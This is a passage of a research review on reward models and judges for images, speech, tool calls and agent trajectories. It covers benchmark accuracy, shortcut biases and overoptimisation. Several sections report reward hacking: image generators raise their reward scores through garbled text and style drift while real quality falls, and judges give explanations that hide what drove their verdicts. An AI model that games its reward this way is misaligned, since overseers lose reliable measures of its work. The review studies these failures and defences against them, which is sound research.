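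*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 pairs of outputs across nine tasks. Four tasks have text outputs, written in response to text, images, video or sound, and the other five have outputs that are images, edited images, video, sound and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and three annotators decided which output meets it better. For example, one criterion for a portrait of an owl-like character is the symmetry of its face, and one for a 3D sword is whether its parts connect as they would in a real weapon. The benchmark has an average of 7.6 criteria for each pair of generated images and 2.7 for each pair of text answers. GPT-4o was right on 86.9% of the text pairs and 69.6% of the generated image pairs.

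### Training on one kind of output

Jin and colleagues then trained judges that give scores on different parts of their data, starting each one from MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model that handles text, images, video and sound. The table excludes ties, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Text | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated video | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
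| None | 74.0% | 66.1% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| Text | 85.3% | 67.2% | 51.5% | 49.8% | 64.2% |
| Answers about images | 85.8% | 73.7% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 66.4% |
| Generated images and video | 59.8% | 55.4% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| All of these | 85.8% | 72.8% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 73.7% |

Training on text comparisons raised the judge's accuracy on text by 11 points but left its accuracy on generated images and video at about chance. Training on generated images and video lowered its accuracy on text by 14 points. Average accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points because large gains and losses offset each other.

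Part of the drop may come from a change of method. The untrained model compared both outputs in words before choosing, while the trained judges scored each output separately through a new layer. But the judge trained on generated images used that same layer and was right 68% of the time, so the method alone can't explain why the text-trained judge was at chance.

Mixed training gave by far the best average, but on the four tasks in the table it only came within a point of the best narrower judge. The mixture seems to have kept the judge from losing one standard while learning another, without making it noticeably better at any of the tasks.

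Training on some kinds of generated output did improve scoring of others. The judge trained on images and video improved from 54.9% to 77.3% on 3D objects and from 48.8% to 65.7% on edited images, although its training data contained neither. The benchmark shows each 3D object as a set of pictures from several angles, which makes that gain less surprising.

Jin and colleagues also correlated accuracy on different tasks across all the models they tested. The correlations were 0.8 to 0.9 among text, image and video understanding, and mostly 0.7 to 0.8 among image, video and 3D generation. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so these correlations are weak evidence of a shared skill. The training results are more informative, and they suggest that how well a model judges answers about images does little to predict how well it judges generated images.

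Stating the new standard in the prompt may not fully override a model's existing preferences. Jin and colleagues first asked models for their preferences without giving a criterion, then measured accuracy separately on the pairs where the criterion required the opposite choice. Accuracy on those pairs was about 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and about 18% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Text first, then pictures

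Wang and colleagues report that MSRL, the staged method that begins with text comparisons, scored higher on generated images and video than a generative judge trained only on the multimodal comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, MSRL scored 75.7% on images, against 70.2% for the judge. On video, it scored 81.4% against 68.3% on one benchmark and 80.1% against 78.2% on another.

MSRL's 13-point gain on video is partly due to a weak baseline. The 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 7.6 points lower on that benchmark than the 4-billion-parameter one, and MSRL's gain at the smaller size was 4.7 points. On images, MSRL led the score-giving baseline by only 3.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.4 at 4 billion.

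These results are compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding, because MSRL's judge later trained on comparisons of generated images and video. Text may be a useful starting point even though it is a poor substitute for such comparisons. Wang and colleagues removed the text stage only in their tests on image understanding, so their results don't show how much of the gain on generated output came from text.

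### Predicting preferences without understanding the picture

A judge can learn which pictures people like while getting worse at telling what is in them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, separated the two abilities by giving the judge a correct and an incorrect description of the same image. This counterfactual test changes only the feature that should decide the verdict. Three widely used older judges, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, scored between 49% and 52% on two tests of objects' relative positions, and 53% to 56% on one counting test.

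HPSv3 is a newer judge, built by training the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on human preferences. The training raised the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 56.6% to 66.8%, but lowered its average on the visual tests from 89.4% to 76.5%. It weakened the skills a judge needs to check an image against its prompt.

Su and colleagues blame the structure of preference data. Two images made from one prompt usually differ in sharpness and style as well as in content. Suppose the score for image x and prompt c is the sum of an appearance term a(x) and a matching term m(x, c). The gap between two images is then

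[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)]

Training can fit people's choices by adjusting either the appearance term, a(x), or the matching term, and appearance may be easier to learn. If the comparison instead uses one image and two prompts, a(x) cancels and only the matching term remains. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 such comparisons from existing visual question datasets, including one between "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mix of these and about 120,000 ordinary preferences.

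| Training | Human preferences | Visual tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Ordinary preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary preferences and same-image pairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |

The new pairs restored the average without reducing accuracy on preferences, but the effect was uneven. Counting accuracy on one test rose from 59.0% to 71.7%, while accuracy on one spatial test fell from 78.9% to 74.5%. The training pairs have the same format as the tests, which probably helped. The judge was also slightly better than its rivals at picking images, which is a more independent check. When it chose among 50 candidates from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its picks showed the requested objects, colours, positions and numbers, compared with 62.4% for the next-best judge.

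Averaging the trained model's weights with those of the original model did not help, although merging had worked well for transferring text preferences to a model that judges answers about images. The merged models fell short on visual understanding and never beat the fully trained model on preferences.

A single accuracy figure can hide even larger differences between criteria. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) lists results for HPS-v2.1 on a benchmark that tests each criterion separately. HPS-v2.1 picked the image with fewer visual defects 93.5% of the time and the one that better matched the prompt 70.1% of the time, but it picked the safer image only 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on which kinds of pairs the test contains.

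### What selection does to a judge

All these accuracy figures come from fixed sets of pairs. In use, a judge's scores often determine which outputs are kept, so those outputs are not a representative sample. This selection can lead to reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. For images, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as scores going up while people judge the pictures to be worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists typical symptoms, including ignored instructions, a loss of variety, and gigantic text overlays from generators whose reward depends on rendering text.

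Picking the highest-scoring of n candidates is enough to exploit a reward model's errors, even without any training. Suppose the true quality of a generator's images follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A judge scores 99% of them perfectly. The remaining 1% are glossy portraits that ignore the prompt and have a true quality of 30, but the judge gives each a 90.

| Candidates | Chance of picking a glossy portrait | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
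|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 4% | 61.5 | 59.1 |
| 16 | 15% | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 84.5 | 46.5 |

In a test on random pairs, only about 2% of pairs would contain exactly one glossy portrait, so the flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by at most 2 points. The judge is still very useful for choosing among 16 candidates, but with 100 it does worse than picking at random, even though its scores there are the highest in the table. Its confidence is also misleading. A 40-point lead over an average image looks like near certainty, so passing low-confidence verdicts to a person would not catch these errors.

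*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. It used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy judges on the gold model's verdicts. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score's gain followed the curve

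gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's usual ones. It is 0.8 for 4 candidates and 1.9 for 100. α sets the initial benefit and β sets the damage from overoptimisation, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the peak predictable for other sizes.

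The highest true gain rises slowly with the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits this gain as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over the experiment's range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) increases by only 40%.

### Five million votes and a missing instruction

The best test of whether more human data solves the problem for images comes from Arena, a site where people vote between the outputs of two unnamed models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, covering images from more than 100 generators. It then uses the reward model to train FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator, by reinforcement learning.

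When the generator was trained on this reward alone, its score kept rising but its images did not improve. Ban and colleagues had two language models compare the trained generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts from real users. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the trained version 50.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no change, and GPT-5.4 picked it only 41.7% of the time. These figures are for the best of five checkpoints, so stopping training earlier would not have helped. In Gemini's comparisons, the trained generator followed prompts less well than the original and got worse at it with more training, though its images remained at least as attractive.

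Ban and colleagues suggest that a single score lets gains in appearance offset missing content. Votes also provide little information about omissions, because any one requested object matters in few comparisons. The images people voted on were made before this judge existed, so no generator had been trained against it. A judge can predict votes on such images well and still fail on images from a generator trained to maximize its score.

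Their remedy adds three separate checks to the preference score:

- **Requested content.** A language model turns each prompt into yes/no questions, about 18 on average. For a colouring page with a mandala, they include whether there is a mandala and whether it is symmetrical. If the first answer is no, the second counts as no automatically. The reward is the share of yes answers.
- **Unwanted additions.** Other questions ask whether the image is free of things the user didn't want. They apply only to the roughly 30% of prompts that a classifier labels strict, such as a spaceship "with no background". "Cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so the check is off.
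- **Observed hacking.** After a first round of training, the team examined 205 failures and found two recurring ones. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photographs when users had asked for another style. A detector for each now cancels any positive preference reward for an image that shows the fault.

The detectors can veto an above-average score but never add reward. If an image's preference score is 1.5 above average and a detector finds garbled text, the 1.5 becomes zero, while a score of −0.5 is unchanged. Ban and colleagues also tried replacing the veto with a bonus for passing the detectors, which gave the generator another score to optimize. With Gemini as the judge, the generator's win rate was 52.6% with the bonus and 63.5% with the veto.

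| Rewards used to train FLUX.2-dev | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Also unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Also hacking detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding both preference and requested content. Neither reward worked alone, and a generator rewarded only for including requested content produced washed-out pictures. The check on additions helped in Gemini's evaluation but made almost no difference in GPT-5.4's. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini's verdicts to choose the checkpoints, which probably inflates the Gemini results. The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they changed which prompts the model won. Averaging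 the two models kept some of the strengths of each.

Human votes support the combined method. On Arena's live leaderboard, the final FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points over the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The preference-only version did not go to a live vote, so the evidence against it comes from the two language models, which were told to weigh faithfulness to the prompt and may have judged it more harshly than human voters would.

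Training the judge on more votes still helped alongside the other checks. With the preference and content rewards and the check on additions in place, the win rate rose from 53.7% with a judge trained on about 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

The failure was worse on a second generator, Ideogram-4, which began with a higher leaderboard rating. Training made its text less legible, so Ban and colleagues added a reward for correct lettering to every run. Even then, the version trained on preference won only 26.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 28.5% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Training on the combined rewards raised these win rates to 55.3% and 62.3%. FLUX.2-dev had not required a lettering reward, so a set of rewards that is enough for one generator can be inadequate for another.

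## Judging speech: whether the judge uses the sound or only the words

A transcript keeps the words of a recording but drops the tone, emphasis, emotion and pace, along with most of what identifies the speaker. Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "So my flight leaves tomorrow instead." The assistant could reply, "Nice, an extra day! Shall I find you something to do?" or "I'm sorry, that's a pain. Shall I look for a different flight tonight?" The first reply suits a user who sounds delighted, and the second suits one who sounds fed up. A judge that reads only the transcript has to give the same verdict for both users, so it can only guess which reply is better.

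Judges that work from text versions of speech do badly in tests where delivery matters. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges preferred a recording of real people to a synthetic version of the same conversation. GPT-4o, working from recordings converted to text, was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding measurements of the sound to the transcript doesn't necessarily help. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges transcripts with written descriptions such as "mean pitch is high". The judges identified the right emotion out of eight only 13% to 19% of the time.

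Most speech judges are now audio language models, which receive the recording itself through an audio encoder. The input-removal test, used earlier on judges of images, gives a first idea of how much they need the recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) reports that eight such models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy on question-answering benchmarks when the audio was missing. *GlobeAudio* (2026), a benchmark with questions written to depend on the recording, reports a sharp drop for Qwen3-Omni-Flash without the audio, from about 72% to 47%, but the model still kept 65% of its accuracy, which is within the same range. Some of the retained accuracy may come from guessing.

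These models were answering questions, not judging replies. Removing the audio also can't show whether a model uses how the voice sounds, because a model that uses only the words in a recording will do worse without it too.

### Changing the voice but not the words

A counterfactual test can show whether a judge uses the sound or only the words. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) synthesised 189 sentences, each with two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness, and produced a spoken reply to suit each emotion. The judge received one recording and both replies, and had to choose the better reply. A judge that ignores the voice will choose the same reply for both versions of a sentence, so it will be right exactly half the time.

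The table shows four of the 11 judges tested. For the last column, each judge received both recordings and had to match them with the two replies. Guessing would get 50% on this task too.

| Judge | One recording | One recording, told to focus on tone | Both recordings, told to focus on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
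| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 54.1% |

Without the hint about tone, every judge was close to chance. No judge outside the Gemini family scored above 58.4% in any of the three conditions.

People also found this task hard. Eight listeners given the same hint got between 54% and 100% right, with a median of 63%, so Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical listener. Some of the synthetic voices may not have conveyed the intended emotion clearly.

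A harder test with whole conversations gives better evidence that the judges fall short of people. In each pair of conversations, the words before the final reply are identical, but the user starts to sound upset after a different failure by the assistant. The better reply addresses that failure. Human listeners got 88% to 94% of these right. No judge got more than 54.5%, even when the prompt explained that the user's tone would change and that the timing mattered. The newer Gemini models were no better on this test than the older ones.

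The Gemini models succeed when given both recordings, which shows that they can detect the difference in tone. One possible reason they do much worse with a single recording is that they score one of the replies higher regardless of how the user sounds. A judge with that bias would be wrong on one of the two recordings when it hears each alone, but the bias can't determine how it matches the two recordings to the two replies. Miller and colleagues checked that the replies were of similar quality, but a judge may still favor one for reasons such a check would miss. A deployed judge will normally have only one recording, so its success at matching overstates how reliable it will be.

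### Recognising an emotion and acting on it

Miller and colleagues also tested the two steps of the single-sentence task separately, again telling the models to focus on tone. When asked which of two emotions a recording conveyed, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.5% of the time and GPT-4o 59.0%. When given the correct emotion beside the transcript and asked for the better reply, Gemini 3 Pro was right 96.6% of the time and GPT-4o 92.6%. GPT-4o's main problem was therefore recognising the emotion.

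Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong reply in 26% of cases where it had passed both separate tests. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine the two skills, but luck may explain some of these failures. A model could get 76.5% on a two-way choice by recognising 53% of the emotions and guessing the rest. If it also guessed the reply whenever it had guessed the emotion, guessing alone would produce a failure rate of about 15%.

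Splitting the task into two steps helped some judges. Miller and colleagues had each model name the emotion, then gave it the transcript with its own answer attached and asked for the better reply. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 53.8% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. Converting speech to text can improve a judge's accuracy if the text includes the feature the verdict depends on. The developer has to know in advance which feature that is, and the model has to be able to recognise it.

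### Judges that can't call a tie

A judge often has to compare two recordings. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa et al., 2026) contains 5,175 pairs of recordings that differ in speaking style, pace, emphasis, or the speaker's age or gender. The judge decides which clip better fits an instruction, such as to whisper, or declares a tie. Human listeners averaged 79.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest with 61.5%, followed by Kimi-Audio with 50.2%, GPT-4o Audio with 46.4% and Qwen2.5-Omni with 44.0%. SpeechJudge, a model trained on human preferences about naturalness, scored 33.8%, about chance level on most of the test.

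The judges did much worse when neither clip was better. These are the results for speaking style:

| Judge | Pairs with a better clip | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 81.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 69.0% | 3.8% |
| SpeechJudge | 63.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.0% | 17.6% |

A judge that picks a winner between two equally suitable clips is overconfident, and a benchmark with no ties would not detect this.

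Jeon and colleagues also conclude that the judges rely heavily on wording when they assess style. Gemini was right on 83.8% of style pairs in which both clips had the same words, but on only 36.6% when the words differed. Listeners did equally well on both. However, the published figures for all five models are almost exactly what we would see if all the ties, pairs in which neither clip was better, were among those with different words. If so, Gemini was right on about 74% of the pairs with different words that weren't ties, and most of the 47-point gap came from missed ties. With ties excluded, GPT-4o Audio would have done slightly better when the words differed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the judges can't identify ties, but weak evidence that they judge style by the words.

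### The order of the clips

A judge's verdict can also depend on which clip comes first. Park and colleagues presented pairs in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times, which means it picked a different clip each time. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time.

When the two clips were joined into one recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time in all four tasks. GPT-Audio did so on 97% of pairs in which one clip was clean and the other very noisy, a difference that should be obvious. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 5% of those pairs, but on 42% when choosing the more natural of two synthetic voices. Audio Flamingo 3 always chose the same position on the noise task, but did so on 10% of pairs when asked which speaker sounded more emotional. A judge that passes this check on one task may fail it on another.

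Supplying the clips as separate inputs reduced the problem for GPT-Audio, but its choices were still no better than chance. The same change made the problem much worse for Gemini 3 Flash on one task, deciding which of two clips had the same speaker as a third. It chose the same position on 17% of trials when the clips were joined and on all trials when they were separate. An audit's results may therefore not apply if the developer later changes how the judge receives the audio.

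### What agreement with listeners can hide

Speech judges, like image judges, can agree with people by relying on a shortcut. If listeners prefer the louder clip in 70% of a benchmark's pairs, a judge that compares only volume will agree with them 70% of the time.

Park and colleagues found that judges can follow a text label even when they also have the recording. Some evaluation systems give the judge a text description of a recording that includes an emotion label from a separate classifier. With the classifier's correct predictions in the description, five of the six judges scored 80%, the same as the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers inserted wrong labels and also supplied the recording, five judges fell to 10% or less. GPT-Audio had identified 29% of the emotions from audio alone, but with a wrong label it got none right.

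When the judge relies on the classifier's label, the 80% measures the classifier, and the judge adds nothing. Relying on the label isn't unreasonable, because the classifier is usually right and the judge is right 29% of the time.

Judges copied wrong labels less often when they could easily check them against the audio. In another experiment, Park and colleagues supplied the recording with a wrong reference label but no description. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the wrong emotion 58% to 85% of the time, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt, but never repeated a wrong language. Audio Flamingo 3, the best of the six at recognising emotions, repeated wrong emotion labels less often than Gemini did, but it was an exception on language. It identified the language correctly in 99% of clips without a label, yet repeated a wrong language label 89% of the time when the label appeared as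 a hint in the scoring instructions.

### Louder, fuller and happier speech

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked for acoustic shortcuts, which are easily detected features of the sound that influence a verdict more than they should. They tested four specialised speech judges and two Gemini models, and compared the judges' choices with those of 15 listeners. The table shows how often the five judges that can compare clips chose the altered one, counting ties as half.

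| Altered clip | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording, 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Same meaning in fuller wording | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral voice | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral voice | 40.3% | 21.7% |

Clip length alone doesn't explain the preference for fuller wording. When Huo and colleagues lengthened the shorter sentence, the judges chose the longer version over the original only 41% of the time if silence had been added and 46% if the sentence had been repeated. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it reduced its preference for fuller wording only from 70.1% to 69.5%.

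Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more biased than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, both towards loud clips (61.6% against 56.6%) and towards fuller wording (70.1% against 66.4%). Newer models therefore don't necessarily rely on fewer shortcuts.

Listeners favoured the louder clips at least as strongly as the judges did, though this comparison is rough because the listeners heard only 60 different pairs. Volume is not evidence of a synthetic voice's quality, since anyone can turn it up, but a judge trained on listeners' choices would learn to reward it and might agree with people more as a result. A speech model trained against such a judge could raise its score by producing louder speech. Huo and colleagues recommend equalising the volume and trimming silence before using a judge, unless the judge is meant to assess those features.

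Scoring clips one at a time can hide these preferences. One specialised judge, SQ-LLM, gave the original and louder clips identical scores, but chose the louder one 59.1% of the time when it compared them directly.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Written explanations did little to reveal the shortcuts. UniSRM, another specialised judge, chose the louder clip 57.5% of the time, but none of its explanations contained words such as "loud" or "volume". All of them mentioned general qualities such as naturalness or prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Volume probably decided only a minority of the verdicts, so its absence from any one explanation proves little, but a developer who read all of them would not discover the bias.

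Sometimes a judge's explanation describes the sound accurately but draws the wrong conclusion. SpeechJudge scored two recordings of the same human speaker saying the same sentence, giving the neutral one 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. Its explanation correctly described the sad recording as flatter and slower, but treated this as a sign of an artificial voice.

The usual way of producing training explanations may contribute to the problem. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL* that developers often have a model write explanations and keep those whose verdict matches the human choice. This doesn't check the details, so an explanation that cites an awkward pause as a flaw will pass even if the recording has no such pause, as long as its verdict matches.

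Their own judge, REAL-Judge, is trained on explanations that link each observation to a time in the recording. Two audio models examine the clips separately, and a third model prompts them to re-examine passages where their assessments differ. REAL-Judge was more accurate than the model it was built from, but Song and colleagues tested only its choice of clip, not how often the faults it cites occur at the times it gives.

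### What training on speech adds

Training on comparisons of speech makes judges more accurate. REAL-Judge raised agreement with listeners from 68.4% to 84.4% on pairs of Chinese clips with fairly obvious differences, and from 54.0% to 65.4% on subtler pairs from strong synthesisers. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on the obvious pairs, where Gemini scored 79.8%. Gemini scored 67.3% on the subtler pairs, but there were only 207 of them, so its lead could easily be chance. REAL-Judge also ranked the four synthesisers in the subtler test in the right order, although its estimated win rates for two of them were off by 13 to 15 points.

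Specialised training can also make verdicts more stable. *M5-TTS* (2026) describes VoiceJudge, a reward model trained on about 100,000 human comparisons of speech. Swapping the order of the clips changed its preference on only 23 of 311 pairs, or 7.4%. The two systems in that test received very different average scores, so most of the comparisons may have been easy.

The reward model that Lu and colleagues trained on spoken conversations preferred the human recording to the synthetic one in 96.6% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.1% for GPT-4o Audio. When one conversation instead had more natural spoken wording, Gemini preferred it in 98.8% of pairs and GPT-4o Audio in 98.0%. The two general models could recognise conversational language but were much worse at recognising human delivery.

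Lu and colleagues' model also scored 91% to 98% on speech from three synthesisers absent from its training data, so it had not just learned the flaws of one system. But its training labels assume that the human recording is always better, and in a check of 20 random pairs, people agreed with that assumption only 76.7% of the time. If that held across the whole benchmark, a judge that matches the labels 96.6% of the time could match people's choices at most about 80% of the time. The model may partly be detecting synthetic speech. A smaller version was also unreliable across types of recording, scoring 99.4% on conversations from YouTube but 55.4% on acted dialogue.

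Training on several modalities at once may help too. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative judge on about 41,000 comparisons of answers about images, video and sound, labelled by two AI models. The judge compares answers on five criteria, including accuracy and safety, before it chooses one. At 3 billion parameters, training on all three modalities gave 65.1% accuracy on the paper's audio test, against 63.8% for training on sound alone. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 62.4% before training to 66.8%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 66.5%. A version trained without the five criteria reached 64.3%.

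That audio test doesn't measure whether Omni-RRM uses the voice. Kong and colleagues made it by converting the prompts from Anthropic's text comparisons to synthetic speech and keeping the original human verdicts. People had made those verdicts from the text, so an accurate transcript would contain everything the judge needs. The results suggest that Omni-RRM can apply text preferences to spoken requests, and that training on images and video helps. It might still choose the same reply for the user whose flight now leaves tomorrow, however that user sounds.

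## Chat-trained reward models scoring tool calls and plans

A tool call is a short piece of text that names a function and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software then executes it. A reward model trained on chat can take this text directly as input, without a caption, transcript or encoder. If the model scores calls badly, a change of medium can't be the reason, so tool calls isolate the effect of a change of task.

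Suppose a user asks for a timer for an hour and a half, and the tool's description states that durations are in seconds. The judge has to choose between two calls:

- `set_timer(duration=90, label="Roast chicken")`
- `set_timer(duration=5400, label="Roast chicken")`

The call with 90 looks more natural because people often say "90 minutes", but it would set a timer for 90 seconds. The text reward models that Clymer and colleagues tested tended to favour familiar-looking text, and a judge with the same tendency would pick the wrong call. Tool calls also need a different standard from chat, because one wrong argument may make a call fail completely, while a chat answer with a small slip can still be the better one.

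### Single calls

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025), from IBM, tested how well chat-trained reward models score tool calls using FC-RewardBench, a set of 1,500 requests. Each request comes with a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. The requests and correct calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, and the incorrect calls are real mistakes from a pool of 25 language models. Of the incorrect calls, 650 contain a wrong value, such as a player count of 5 instead of 6, and another 403 name the wrong function.

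Most of the eight general reward models tested, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters and score well on RewardBench, transferred poorly to tool calls, although a few did better. Six large language models prompted to compare the calls all scored above 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained their own reward models on 180,000 comparisons between correct and incorrect calls. The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat every other judge in the test, and the version with 1.5 billion beat gpt-oss-120B, which is about 80 times as large. The test probably overstates their ability, because about 73% of its incorrect calls came from models whose mistakes also supplied the training data. The specialised judges may have learned to recognise those models' typical errors.

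Choosing among calls from other models is a more independent test. When the 14-billion-parameter judge picked the best of 32 attempts by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five other benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B got with a single attempt. Stronger models benefited less, and one with 32 billion parameters gained 2.1 points.

The specialised judge also made some results worse. With Qwen3-1.7B, it cut total errors on BFCL's single-turn tasks from 742 to 573, but errors on requests that no tool could satisfy rose from 185 to 210. It seems to score making a call above making none. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it lowered the accuracy of all four xLAM-2 agents that Agarwal and colleagues list, in one case from 67.0% to 61.6%. Nearly half of its training comparisons came from multi-turn conversations, so a lack of multi-turn training data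 doesn't explain the drop.

A single score for a whole call also may not show which part is wrong. *ToolPRM* (2026) describes a reward model that scores the choice of function and each argument separately, and reports that this model predicts correctness better than models that score whole calls.

### Harder wrong answers

FC-RewardBench covers only single-turn requests. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Model to Critique Them All* that its wrong answers are too easy for strong judges to spot; 56% of those answers came from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Their own benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs. It includes multi-turn tasks and takes its wrong answers from seven of the best tool-using models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

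| Judge | Type | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 61.5% | 37.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Score-giving | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Score-giving | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompted | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tool calls | Generative | 71.9% | 52.1% |

An earlier release of DeepSeek-V3 was among the judges that scored above 80% on FC-RewardBench. Part of the drop on TRBench-BFCL comes from stricter scoring. Prompted and generative judges see each pair in both orders and must be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Score-giving models have to rank each pair correctly only once, which raises the guessing rate to 50%. Under that easier rule, Claude's 64.2% could be as high as 82%. Li and colleagues suggest that score-giving models may transfer to tool use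 better than generative ones, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

Accuracy still depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. Under the same scoring rule, Skywork-Reward-8B judged 92% of the single-turn requests that need several calls at once correctly, but only 60% of the multi-turn ones. Because a benchmark score depends as much on the wrong answers as on the judge, a developer who wants to supervise a strong agent needs to test the judge on mistakes made by that agent or one like it.

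Li and colleagues trained their specialised judge on 30,000 comparisons labelled by a rule instead of human raters. The rule gives no credit to a response with the wrong number of calls. Otherwise, each call scores the share of its arguments that match a reference, so a call with three of four arguments right scores 0.75. The judge can therefore be trained to prefer a call that scores 0.75 over one that scores 0.5, even when both would fail.

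The training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14 points. In *ToolRM*, the published version of the same work, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) report gains of up to 17.9 points and also train models that output scores. But large benchmark gains can shrink in use. When the judges picked the best of 16 calls on a separate test, the 2025 judge beat its untrained counterpart by only 1.3 points.

### Whole trajectories

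An agent needs several tool calls for most tasks, and the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions is called a trajectory. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests judges on pairs of trajectories. Of its 1,171 pairs, 484 involve planning, 361 involve recovery from a tool error, 275 involve requests that the available tools can't help with, and 51 test whether the agent refuses harmful requests.

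Language models supplied the labels by scoring each trajectory against written criteria. Two people also independently compared 291 of the pairs. They agreed least on planning, where their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71. That is roughly 85% agreement if their choices were evenly split. Their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't measure how often people would agree with the labels.

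The table shows results for five of the 21 judges. Random guessing scores 50% for every type of judge because the benchmark averages results across the two orders. The overall average also includes two planning categories not shown in the table.

| Judge | Type | Easy single-turn plans | Hard multi-turn plans | Error recovery | Unhelpful tools | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
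| Inf-ORM-70B | Score-giving | 79.9% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Score-giving | 64.9% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 65.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% |
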